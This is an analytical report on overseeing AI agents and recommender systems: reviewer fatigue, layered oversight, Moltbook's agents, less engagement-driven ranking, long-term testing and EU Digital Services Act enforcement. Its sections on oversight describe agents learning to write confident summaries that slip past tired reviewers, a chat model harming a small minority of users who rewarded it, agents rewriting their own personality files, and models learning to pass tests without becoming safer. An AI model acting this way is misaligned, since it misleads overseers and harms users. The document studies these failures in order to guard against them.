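### Why a reliable agent is hard to watch

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less they know about what is going on, so people are least prepared to take over when they most need to. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

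Some of the damage they describe happens within a single session. When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user learns to approve without reading, which they call approval fatigue. People also tend to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. Over a longer period, someone who no longer does a task may lose the skill needed to judge it, and a newcomer may never acquire it. After a year of approving posts, the stove company's manager might struggle to write one or to explain why one was wrong.

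Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But their position paper reports no experiment of its own, and writing an essay with AI differs from overseeing an agent. The evidence supports the claim that people check a helpful tool less carefully than they should, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that overseeing agents for months damages a person's judgement.

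People also have an economic reason not to pay attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay required to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. The summary gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that checking a post properly takes a reviewer effort worth 10 cents. The company can't see whether she checked it, but it withholds her pay for that post if she lets it through and it turns out to be bad. If one post in 20 is bad, she needs at least $2 a post to make checking worthwhile, because skipping the check saves 10 cents but carries a 1-in-20 risk of losing $2. If one post in 1,000 is bad, she needs at least $100 a post.

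No company would pay $100 to have a social media post checked. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a company in this position might rationally skip the human check and accept occasional failures, limit its use of AI, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The calculation assumes that the reviewer cares only about money and effort, which is too cynical about many people. Even so, a conscientious reviewer who has approved 900 good posts in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

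Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the agent itself worse. A tired reviewer might approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the company counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the agent learns to write confident summaries that leave out complications, which makes the next plan even easier to approve without thinking. The approval has become an attention signal, with the same weakness as a thumbs-up. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't report observing it. Experiments by Williams and colleagues make it more plausible, because their model learned to exploit a small minority of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies.

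Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and the person has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. People might learn which tasks an agent does badly and focus their attention on those, as some of the workshop participants did. Bastani and Cachon's work lends this some support, since it suggests that oversight costs less when an AI system's strengths and weaknesses are predictable.

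### Dividing the work of oversight

Most of these difficulties are worst for a single person who tries to approve everything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the work among three layers of people, partly because EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The first layer watches individual outputs in real time and can stop or correct them. The second looks for patterns across many outputs and can have the system redesigned or retrained. The third makes sure that the organisation obeys the law and its contracts.

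The most important overseers of an agent that seeks an audience may be the people who look for patterns across many posts or messages. The stove company's manager could reasonably approve each of 60 slightly provocative posts, while an analyst who read three months of posts together would see that the account had become quarrelsome. Similarly, ChatGPT's effect on Allan Brooks was much clearer over weeks of conversation than in any one message.

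Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is a better test than whether someone approved each post, but it can be slow. If one post in 1,000 is bad and the agent publishes 60 a day, it would publish only about two bad posts a month without oversight, so the company would need many months to tell whether a reviewer was making a difference.

Planting known errors would give an answer sooner, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it as one of several ways to test whether overseers are attentive. It would also lower the pay needed to make checking worthwhile. If the company slipped a fake bad post into every 20, and the reviewer couldn't tell the fakes from the rest, about $2 a post would again be enough. They also suggest that overseers record their own opinion before seeing the agent's, regularly do the task without AI, and have no personal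 stake in approval. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that the measurements can become targets.

A reviewer also has to understand what an agent did. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at an ordinary speed.

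Checking only the answer can also be misleading. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass. But when the researchers looked at its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed.

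Passi and Singh want agents to show overseers only a few signs of trouble that they can act on. One of the biologists used a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The stove company might similarly track complaints per thousand views, or set an alert for any picture of a stove indoors. But these signs would catch only the dangers that someone had thought of in advance.

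They also argue that a pause button is useful only to someone who already knows what the agent can do, sees what it is doing, and has real control over its permissions. Companies that build agents have to make this possible, and companies that deploy them have to give overseers the time and authority to act. Otherwise the overseer becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that others caused. Naming such an overseer would not satisfy the tracing condition, because the overseer wouldn't understand the system they were answering for.

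These proposals address the right problems, but there is little evidence that they work. Passi helped write both the primer and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement between the two adds little support. The laboratory fieldwork shows in detail how oversight can fail, but it doesn't compare outcomes with and without the recommended changes.

### Who was in charge on Moltbook

In early 2026, many people thought they were watching agents that nobody was overseeing on Moltbook, a forum like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. The agents vote on each other's posts, gain followers and build up karma, a score based on how others receive them. Within days of the site's opening in late January, agents seemed to have claimed consciousness, founded a religion based on crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. Meta bought the site in March, according to *Behavioral Determinants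 of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026).

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much of this people had prompted. Moltbook's agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes each agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore reasoned that agents left alone should post at regular intervals, and measured this for each account:

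coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours scores about 0.16. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people:

| Score | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share of classified accounts |
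|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Influenced by people | 5,387 | 54.8% |

Li had posts from 55,932 agents over 14 days but could not classify the 82% that had posted fewer than five times. The percentages therefore describe only the 9,838 busiest accounts. The accounts Li classed as autonomous were less than 3% of all accounts that posted.

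Irregular timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits would score about 0.7, which counts as unclear, even if nobody had touched it since setup. Li accepts that an agent's personality or technical faults could also make its timing irregular. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and so couldn't measure how often it was wrong. Timing was also unrelated to whether posts looked promotional or to what kind of person owned the agent.

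Li relies mainly on a security breach that took Moltbook offline, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as proof that agents run by people came back first, but elsewhere writes that agents with regular timing did. Since every agent needed its owner's help to return, the order may mostly show which owners were paying attention.

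The paper also traces six of the themes that made Moltbook famous and finds that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence, because Li could classify only four of the six original authors by their timing, and four accounts picked at random from the 9,838 would have a 51% chance of including no autonomous one. Li also cites better evidence from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several of the most popular screenshots to people's marketing accounts or found that the posts in them had never existed.

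A person may still control accounts that post at regular intervals. Four accounts produced 131,399 comments, about a third of those that Li analysed, nearly all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments typically came 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four, but the accounts' comments were more varied than usual, which fits that conclusion less well. Whoever ran the accounts certainly didn't type each comment, but could presumably have stopped the campaign at any time.

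People also influence agents that they leave alone for days. Wilson and colleagues put 13 agents on Moltbook for a week and varied their settings. The biggest differences came from a file in which the owner describes the agent's personality. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words a message, while one designed to explain things averaged 261. Changing the underlying model had a smaller effect, with averages between 92 and 216 words. Each setting had only one agent, so we can't tell from the study how much two identical agents would have differed. But a gap this large that matches the owners' instructions is unlikely to be chance.

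Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that 18.4% of 39,026 Moltbook posts contained language urging some action, and that these posts were more likely than others to draw warnings in reply. They interpret the warnings as a sign that agents can regulate each other without human oversight. But they assume that the agents wrote everything without human involvement, and their list of action words includes common ones such as "do" and "use". This evidence is too weak for an operator to rely on other agents to catch its own agent's mistakes.

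These studies also do not show that Moltbook's agents learned to seek votes. Li found that discussions started by accounts with irregular timing attracted more comments on average (24.3 compared with 14.7). Li suggests that people had written those posts to provoke a response. If so, Moltbook is better evidence of people using agents to get attention than of agents pursuing it for themselves.

Most of these agents therefore probably had someone in charge of them, but not necessarily someone who oversaw them well. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 agents per account, though most of those agents never posted in the period that Li studied. The same security flaw let people post as any agent, and 39% of the comments that Li collected had no author's name. An owner could switch off an agent, but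 the site made it almost impossible to trace a post to an owner, so someone harmed by a post might be unable to find the owner, who could plausibly deny involvement.

An owner's influence over an agent can also fade. Wilson and colleagues cite cases in which agents with permission to edit their own personality files drifted from their original character and became hostile. The researchers withheld that permission from all 13 of their own agents. An owner who grants it has to keep rereading the file to know what the agent is now following.

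## Changes to design and testing that would keep operators in control

Rewarding an agent for attention may encourage the same problems that reviewers later look for in its posts. An operator could reduce these problems by rewarding something better than attention. The same is true of feeds and chat assistants, and most of the evidence so far comes from feeds.

### Asking people what they value

Most large platforms already use signals besides engagement to rank content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where academics and staff from seven platforms compared their experience. One common signal is a quality score, which rates a post the same way for every viewer. YouTube, for instance, predicts whether a video is sensationalist. Another is a survey that asks a few randomly chosen users whether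 a particular post was worth their time. The platform trains a model to predict how other users would have answered, then gives that prediction a weight in the ranking formula.

Posts A and B from the earlier example scored 0.30 and 0.38 when a comment had a weight of 10. Suppose the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call A worth their time, and a 30% chance for B. Adding this prediction with a weight of 0.5 raises A's score to 0.60 and B's to 0.53, so A returns to the top. Facebook tried something similar on political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

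The predictions are often poor, though. One platform told the workshop that its predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. People also seldom give a post less than 4 out of 5. Their answers depend heavily on the question, and asking whether they like a post gets different results from asking whether it is good for the world. Cunningham and colleagues point out that staff can experiment with wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. This might help a safety team get a good fix approved, but the survey would then no longer be an independent check on the company.

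What people say they want can also differ from what they respond to. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured this difference among 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten newest from accounts that person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher (a measure of how widely the ratings varied), a slight preference. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the newest. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents.

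Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

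A simple tie-breaking rule may avoid this. Participants could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. The test was small, with only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm. A platform has far more posts, which might include polite ones from the other side that people would be glad to read.

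### Trials of calmer feeds

Nobody in the Twitter audit used the third feed, so it can't show how people would behave with such a feed. The reranking experiment on X can, because its participants used the altered feed for a week. In that experiment, reported in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. For one group, a browser extension moved any post that expressed at least four of them further down the feed. This cut exposure to such posts by 91% and warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about 2 points.

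The researchers found no significant change in time spent, posts, replies, reshares or favourites, and concluded that any effect on engagement would be small. A company might doubt this conclusion, because people with the calmer feed favourited 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The difference could be chance, but if real, it would be a fall of about a sixth.

A larger and longer trial gives a better idea of the cost. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives:

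| Ranking | Change to the feed | Fall in partisan hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected position | Not significant |
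| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources on subjects the user followed | 0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth. The trial measured ten main outcomes, so there was a fair chance that one would look significant by luck. But the effect is probably real, because all five rankings moved hostility in the same direction and the effect is close to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

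Diverse Approval favors posts that both parties would value. A post that delights one party and infuriates the other gets plenty of engagement but scores badly. An internal Facebook study in 2020, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that comments that drew a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. The disappointing result in the trial may be due to the researchers having to rely on a language model's guess about what both parties would value. A platform could instead use the real reactions of people who usually disagree.

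On average, these rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by about 12 seconds, but increased it on X by about 19 seconds. This matters for the argument about competition because X could apparently have adopted most of the rankings alone and gained time from its users. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because those two replaced posts they valued with posts from strangers.

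The trial covered only desktop computers, and it couldn't change what people chose to write. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, since people would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. Facebook's 2018 overhaul shows that people respond to a new formula, though not always as its designers hoped.

### Penalising a ranker for changing its users

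A ranker optimized for good survey answers could still score better by changing the people who give them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect this before a ranker goes live. The operator first trains a model on records of what people were shown and what they chose, so that it can infer each person's preferences and predict how they tend to change. The operator then uses the model to simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a new ranker.

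The next step is to define "safe shifts", meaning changes that the operator trusts not to be a problem. Carroll and colleagues use two benchmarks. One is no change at all. The other is "natural" change, which they define as what would happen if the recommender picked posts at random. They then train the ranker on a score with three parts:

score = engagement at the user's actual tastes + engagement at the user's original tastes + engagement at the user's natural tastes

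All three parts use the same posts, but the second and third estimate how much the user would have enjoyed those posts if the ranker had not changed the user's tastes.

In the earlier example of a user who visits a feed for ten rounds, provocative posts earn more clicks in total because they give the user a taste for provocation. If the user's taste would have stayed the same without the feed, the new score reverses the result:

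| | Serving present taste | Provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at actual taste | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Clicks at original taste | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Clicks at natural taste | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 15.0 | 12.5 |

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who were easier to please once their tastes had moved to certain places. The scores for three of their rankers were:

| Ranker | Actual tastes | Original tastes | Natural tastes |
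|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ranker that planned ahead got the most engagement, but from posts that its users would have slightly disliked at the start. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to their original and natural tastes, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, though few companies would willingly accept it. Compared with the ranker that looks one step ahead, the loss is only about 8%, which is the fairer comparison for a platform that does not yet plan ahead.

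This approach depends on how well the model of users works. Carroll and colleagues also trained rankers entirely on simulated reactions from their learned model. The model estimated a total score of 7.17 for the ranker without a penalty, when the true score was 3.36, and 15.15 for the ranker with one, when the true score was 15.52. It put the two in the right order, but it gave the ranker that most needed catching more than twice its true score. Real people would be harder to model, and operators can never look up their true preferences to check the estimates.

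### Who decides which changes are acceptable

The choice of benchmark is also open to dispute. A random selection from a site full of provocative videos could give people a taste for provocation, and that change would hardly be natural. Carroll and colleagues accept that random posts are a crude stand-in for what a person would choose if they could see everything on offer and choose freely. They also accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes block harmless changes.

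Ashton and Franklin object that neither benchmark accounts for which tastes users want to have. They suggest a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, for instance that they like 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

Users would soon find constant requests for consent as easy to ignore as cookie notices. An operator might do better to ask a small random sample of users which recent changes in their own tastes they welcome, and use the answers to decide which changes to penalise. The operator would still have to decide what to do when users disagree.

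### Removing the reward for influence

An operator can also avoid judging the changes by not rewarding the ranker for them. Ashton and Franklin describe a method from Tom Everitt and others that rewards a recommender according to the preferences a user would have had if they had never used it. In the ten-round example, provocative posts would then earn 3 clicks and posts that match the user's present taste would earn 5. The ranker could still introduce someone to jazz by accident, but it would not be rewarded for the extra clicks that followed.

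The method requires the operator to estimate what each person would have liked if they had never opened the app. A group of people who don't use the product could show how tastes change on average without it, but not how a particular user's tastes would have changed.

The simplest remedy is to shorten the ranker's planning horizon so that it counts only the next reaction. This helps but doesn't solve the problem. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a ranker with this short horizon moved users less strongly than one that planned further ahead, but still in the same direction.

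Companies can also undo the benefit by choosing between short-sighted rankers on their long-term results, and they have good reason to do so. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities, whose standard problem was predicting a ranking change's effect on daily users six months later. A company that picks rankers this way is optimizing for results six months ahead, even if each ranker is optimized for a shorter period. To keep the horizon short in practice, the company would have to limit the weight of long-term use in its launch decisions, or check that a version's gains don't come from changing users in ways they regret.

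### Looking for rare harm

Better rewards and penalties make harm less likely, but the operator still has to find any harmful behaviour that remains. When Williams and colleagues trained a chat model on simulated ratings, it learned to harm the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, and the averages looked normal. Random checks would be a poor way to find behaviour this rare.

Suppose a chatbot behaves harmfully in half of its conversations with a vulnerable 2% of users and never with anyone else. If everyone uses it equally often, 1% of all conversations are harmful. A reviewer who reads 200 random conversations will find two harmful ones on average, and has a 13% chance (0.99 to the power of 200) of finding none. If the reviewer instead reads 200 conversations with vulnerable users, about 100 will be harmful.

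The second sample is also more convincing. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. The random sample will produce about two false alarms along with its two real cases, and a manager could easily dismiss all four as noise. The sample from the vulnerable group will produce one false alarm and 100 real cases.

An operator usually doesn't know which users are vulnerable, but a crude guess is good enough. It could be based on signs such as very long sessions at night or talk of gambling debts. If the guess picks out 10% of users, including all of the vulnerable 2%, then 200 conversations from that group will include about 20 harmful ones, ten times as many as a random sample of the same size. A list of vulnerable people is dangerous in itself, so the operator should keep it away from the teams and models that work on engagement.

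Feeds need the same kind of check. Some participants in the 2024 workshop often saw a ranking change affect people differently depending on their age, country or level of use, while others thought large differences were rare. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. They cite a proposed change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user.

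### Testing whole conversations

Tests of a chat assistant often score single replies, although the worst harm may build up over weeks, as it did for Allan Brooks. A model that supports a user's delusion in 2% of its replies would look fairly safe in such a test. But if each reply carried the same independent risk, a 50-reply conversation would have a 64% chance of including at least one reply that supported the delusion.

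The model reads its earlier replies before it writes the next one, so once it has agreed that the user has made a great discovery, it may be less likely to take that back. An operator can test for this by having simulated users hold long conversations with the model, some over several sessions, in which they gradually become more convinced of something false or more dependent on the chatbot. The test would then score whether, by the end, the model had ever disagreed, suggested talking to someone else, and let the person leave.

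Simulated users may behave less strangely than real people in a crisis, so operators should also test with real conversations that went badly, with permission and names removed. They can replay the first half of such a conversation to a new model to see whether it responds better from that point, but this doesn't test whether the conversation would have reached that point with the new model.

### Comparison groups that last for months

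Some effects appear only after a long time among real users. An operator can detect them by keeping a random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else has switched. Experts brought together by Sigerson and colleagues said that experiments typically last between three days and three months, which they did not think was usually a problem. In 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time.

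But they named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed some quality terms from its ranking, including those that pushed down clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and demoted "trashy" videos. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than the comparison group.

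A short test is therefore most likely to mislead a company about the kind of change a safety team would propose. Published examples probably make such reversals look more common than they are because, as the workshop participants noted, surprising results are more likely to be written up. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year and can't keep them all going for months. But they could run tests of quality and safety changes for that long, and not reject any of these changes based on only two weeks of data.

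A well-meant change can also go wrong because the ranker learns from it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's attempt to reduce night-time use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. Viewers who got the boosted reminders used the platform 14.75% more at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall.

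The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the ranker had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they wanted, and that it began showing them more after the reminders revealed this. If so, the platform could have avoided the problem by putting the reminders outside the feed or by keeping people's responses to them out of the training data. A test that ended with the campaign would have missed the lasting effect, and one without a control group might have missed the increase altogether.

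Comparison groups have their own weaknesses. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with its new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. This is somewhat reassuring about the average user, but it provides little evidence about small groups or about how the ranking affected publishers and political parties. Withholding a protection from the comparison group, as Facebook did when it tested its quality terms, is also an ethical problem.

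### Keeping the power to stop

This testing is useful only if the operator can act on the results. An operator can limit the damage from a mistake by releasing a new version in stages, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. For a chatbot with 500 million weekly users, the first stage would reach 5 million people. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would hurt about 50 of them, compared with 5,000 after a full release. Fifty cases should be enough for the operator to notice if it is looking for them.

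OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update was in effect a small first stage, but it measured approval rather than harm. Each stage needs its own measure of harm and must last long enough for that harm to develop. A three-day stage could not have revealed what happened to Brooks over several weeks.

A launch-blocking test is one that a version must pass before release, whatever its other results. It works best if the operator sets the limit in advance. Suppose the current chatbot behaves harmfully in 10 of 200 test conversations with vulnerable users, and the operator has decided not to release any version that exceeds 15. If a new version behaves harmfully in 25 but brings users back more often, staff can't accept it without openly breaking their own rule. The operator should also keep some test conversations away from the people who train the model, or the model may learn to pass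 the test without becoming safer in other conversations.

With only 200 conversations, a version that is no worse than the current one will sometimes score above 15 by chance and be blocked. The operator can repeat the test on new conversations, provided it decides beforehand how many attempts to allow. Otherwise a team could keep testing until the version passed.

If an operator releases a bad version, it needs an earlier one to return to. It should save the earlier model along with its instructions, its safety filters and a record of which reward signals went into the training. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it chose a version that was still somewhat flattering because older ones were worse at maths and coding. It might have avoided that compromise if it had a version trained on everything except users' ratings. Training such spare versions is expensive, so a company could reserve them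 for major releases and changes to the reward.

A feed that keeps learning is harder to roll back. After the video platform removed the boost for its sleep reminders, the extra use continued because the ranker had learned from people's responses. To undo this, the operator would need a copy of the ranker from before the campaign and would have to exclude the campaign's data when training the next one, though viewers would still remember what they had seen.

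The operator also has to decide who can lower a growth target when it conflicts with safety. This is more complicated than changing a weight, because a platform has objectives at several levels, which Cunningham and colleagues set out as follows:

| Where the objective applies | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| The whole company | Daily users, revenue |
| Team goals over 6 to 12 months | Change in use compared with a group that lacks the new features |
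| Launch decisions after one or two weeks | Change in clicks and views |
| The ranking formula | Predicted chance of a click |

If an engineer adds a quality score to the formula but the launch decision still depends on clicks, the new formula will probably fail the launch review. If it passes, the team may still miss its target and lose its year-end bonus. Someone therefore needs the authority to change the objective in the formula, the launch decision and the bonus targets, and that person's pay should not depend on growth. At Facebook in 2020, only Zuckerberg had that authority, and he made the fix conditional on the engagement metric.

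A chief executive can overrule or dismiss anyone they appoint to this job. But they would have to do so knowingly, and the decision would leave a record, so at least nobody could later attribute it to the metrics.

### Letting users adjust their own feeds

Platforms can also let users do some of the steering. Several now accept requests in plain language or let people edit a list of topics. Small (2026) reports in *Threads Turns 'Dear Algo' Meme Into Official Feature* that Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026 after users had turned complaints to the algorithm into a meme. When users begin a post with those words and say what they want, their feed changes for three days. They can review or cancel their requests, or copy another user's by reposting it. According to Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option*, YouTube has launched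 a similar feature, and X is using its chatbot Grok to help people refine their interests.

Instagram lets people choose topics from a list based on what they do in the app, and it extended this feature to its main feed in June 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. The operator still decides which preferences people can express. They cannot use the feature to ask for more posts from the accounts they follow, as Bell (2026) pointed out in her headline for *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

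Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few percent of their users touched any ranking control apart from following accounts. Making the controls easier to find increased their use, in one case as much as tenfold. Defaults matter even more. A Meta document from 2021 reported that only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, but 35% left it on when Meta had turned it on for them. Letting users say what they want in plain language may suit more people than a page of switches, though workshop participants doubted that users who ignore a button would write whole sentences.

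It is also unclear how well the controls work. Some TikTok users have complained that its "Not Interested" button fails to stop unwanted videos. Researchers can test such claims by having simulated users press a control and recording what the platform recommends next. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used this method on YouTube, and *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) adapted it to TikTok's mobile app. According to the TikTok study, a change large enough for an audit to detect may still be much smaller than users expect. For example, if a button reduced unwanted videos from 20 in 100 to 15, most users would probably think it was broken even though an audit would find that it worked.

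The requests may help the operator more than the few people who make them. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on people's use of small negative controls, such as the X that hides a post, and used its predictions to rank posts for everyone. The prevalence of what it called viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%, and people were 3.3% more likely to call posts worth their time. Organised groups can abuse such signals by hiding or reporting posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much any one user's feedback counts.

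*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a more lasting version of plain-language control. Users could edit a log of all their past instructions at any time and use buttons to make each one stronger or weaker. Someone who keeps clicking on posts and later regrets it could tell the feed to show fewer of them, and the instruction would not expire after three days. No trial has tested the proposal yet, but a platform could run one like that in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), where people compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview or a structured form.

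Such a trial should last for months and record what people see as well as which feed they prefer. It should also study vulnerable users separately. Many people would use a plain-language control to see less of what they regret, but someone who depends on a flattering chatbot or a feed of angry posts could use it to ask for more of the same.

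## What regulators and courts can require

Someone who depends on a flattering chatbot is unlikely to ask for a more critical one, and a company that profits from that dependence may not offer one. A regulator or court can then order the company to look for harm, change the product, or pay for damage already done. Payment alone doesn't steer the system, which keeps running as before unless the company expects to pay again.

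### The duties in the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes close to requiring large platforms to steer their AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each duty leads to the next, and a feed that gives a reply ten times the weight of a like can illustrate how.

Under Article 27, the platform must state the main parameters of its ranker and explain their relative importance. It doesn't have to publish the weights, so X's 2026 release went further than required. Article 38 requires it to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, such as one that shows the newest posts first. Under Article 34, it must assess at least once a year whether its design creates systemic risks, for instance to minors, mental health or public debate. If it finds that the reply weight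 rewards quarrels, Article 35 requires it to reduce the risk, for example by adapting the recommender. Under Article 37, an independent auditor paid by the platform checks its compliance every year. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study the risks.

Much depends on the risk assessment, which the company writes. A company that looks only at averages may miss rare harm and so find nothing to fix. The auditor could object to the method, and researchers could find the harm independently, but both would have to know where to look.

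### What the EU has found so far

The European Commission, which enforces these duties, applied them to addictive design in 2026. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also found TikTok's tools for limiting screen time too easy to dismiss (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

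The Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram in July. On 6 November it said TikTok's For You feed could lead people into "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as depression or body image. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reported that the Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed, and that TikTok rejects the accusation.

| Date | Company and subject | Stage reached |
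|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TikTok, researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding |
| December 2025 | TikTok, advertising transparency | Closed, with binding commitments |
| February 2026 | TikTok, addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta, addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok, rabbit holes in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

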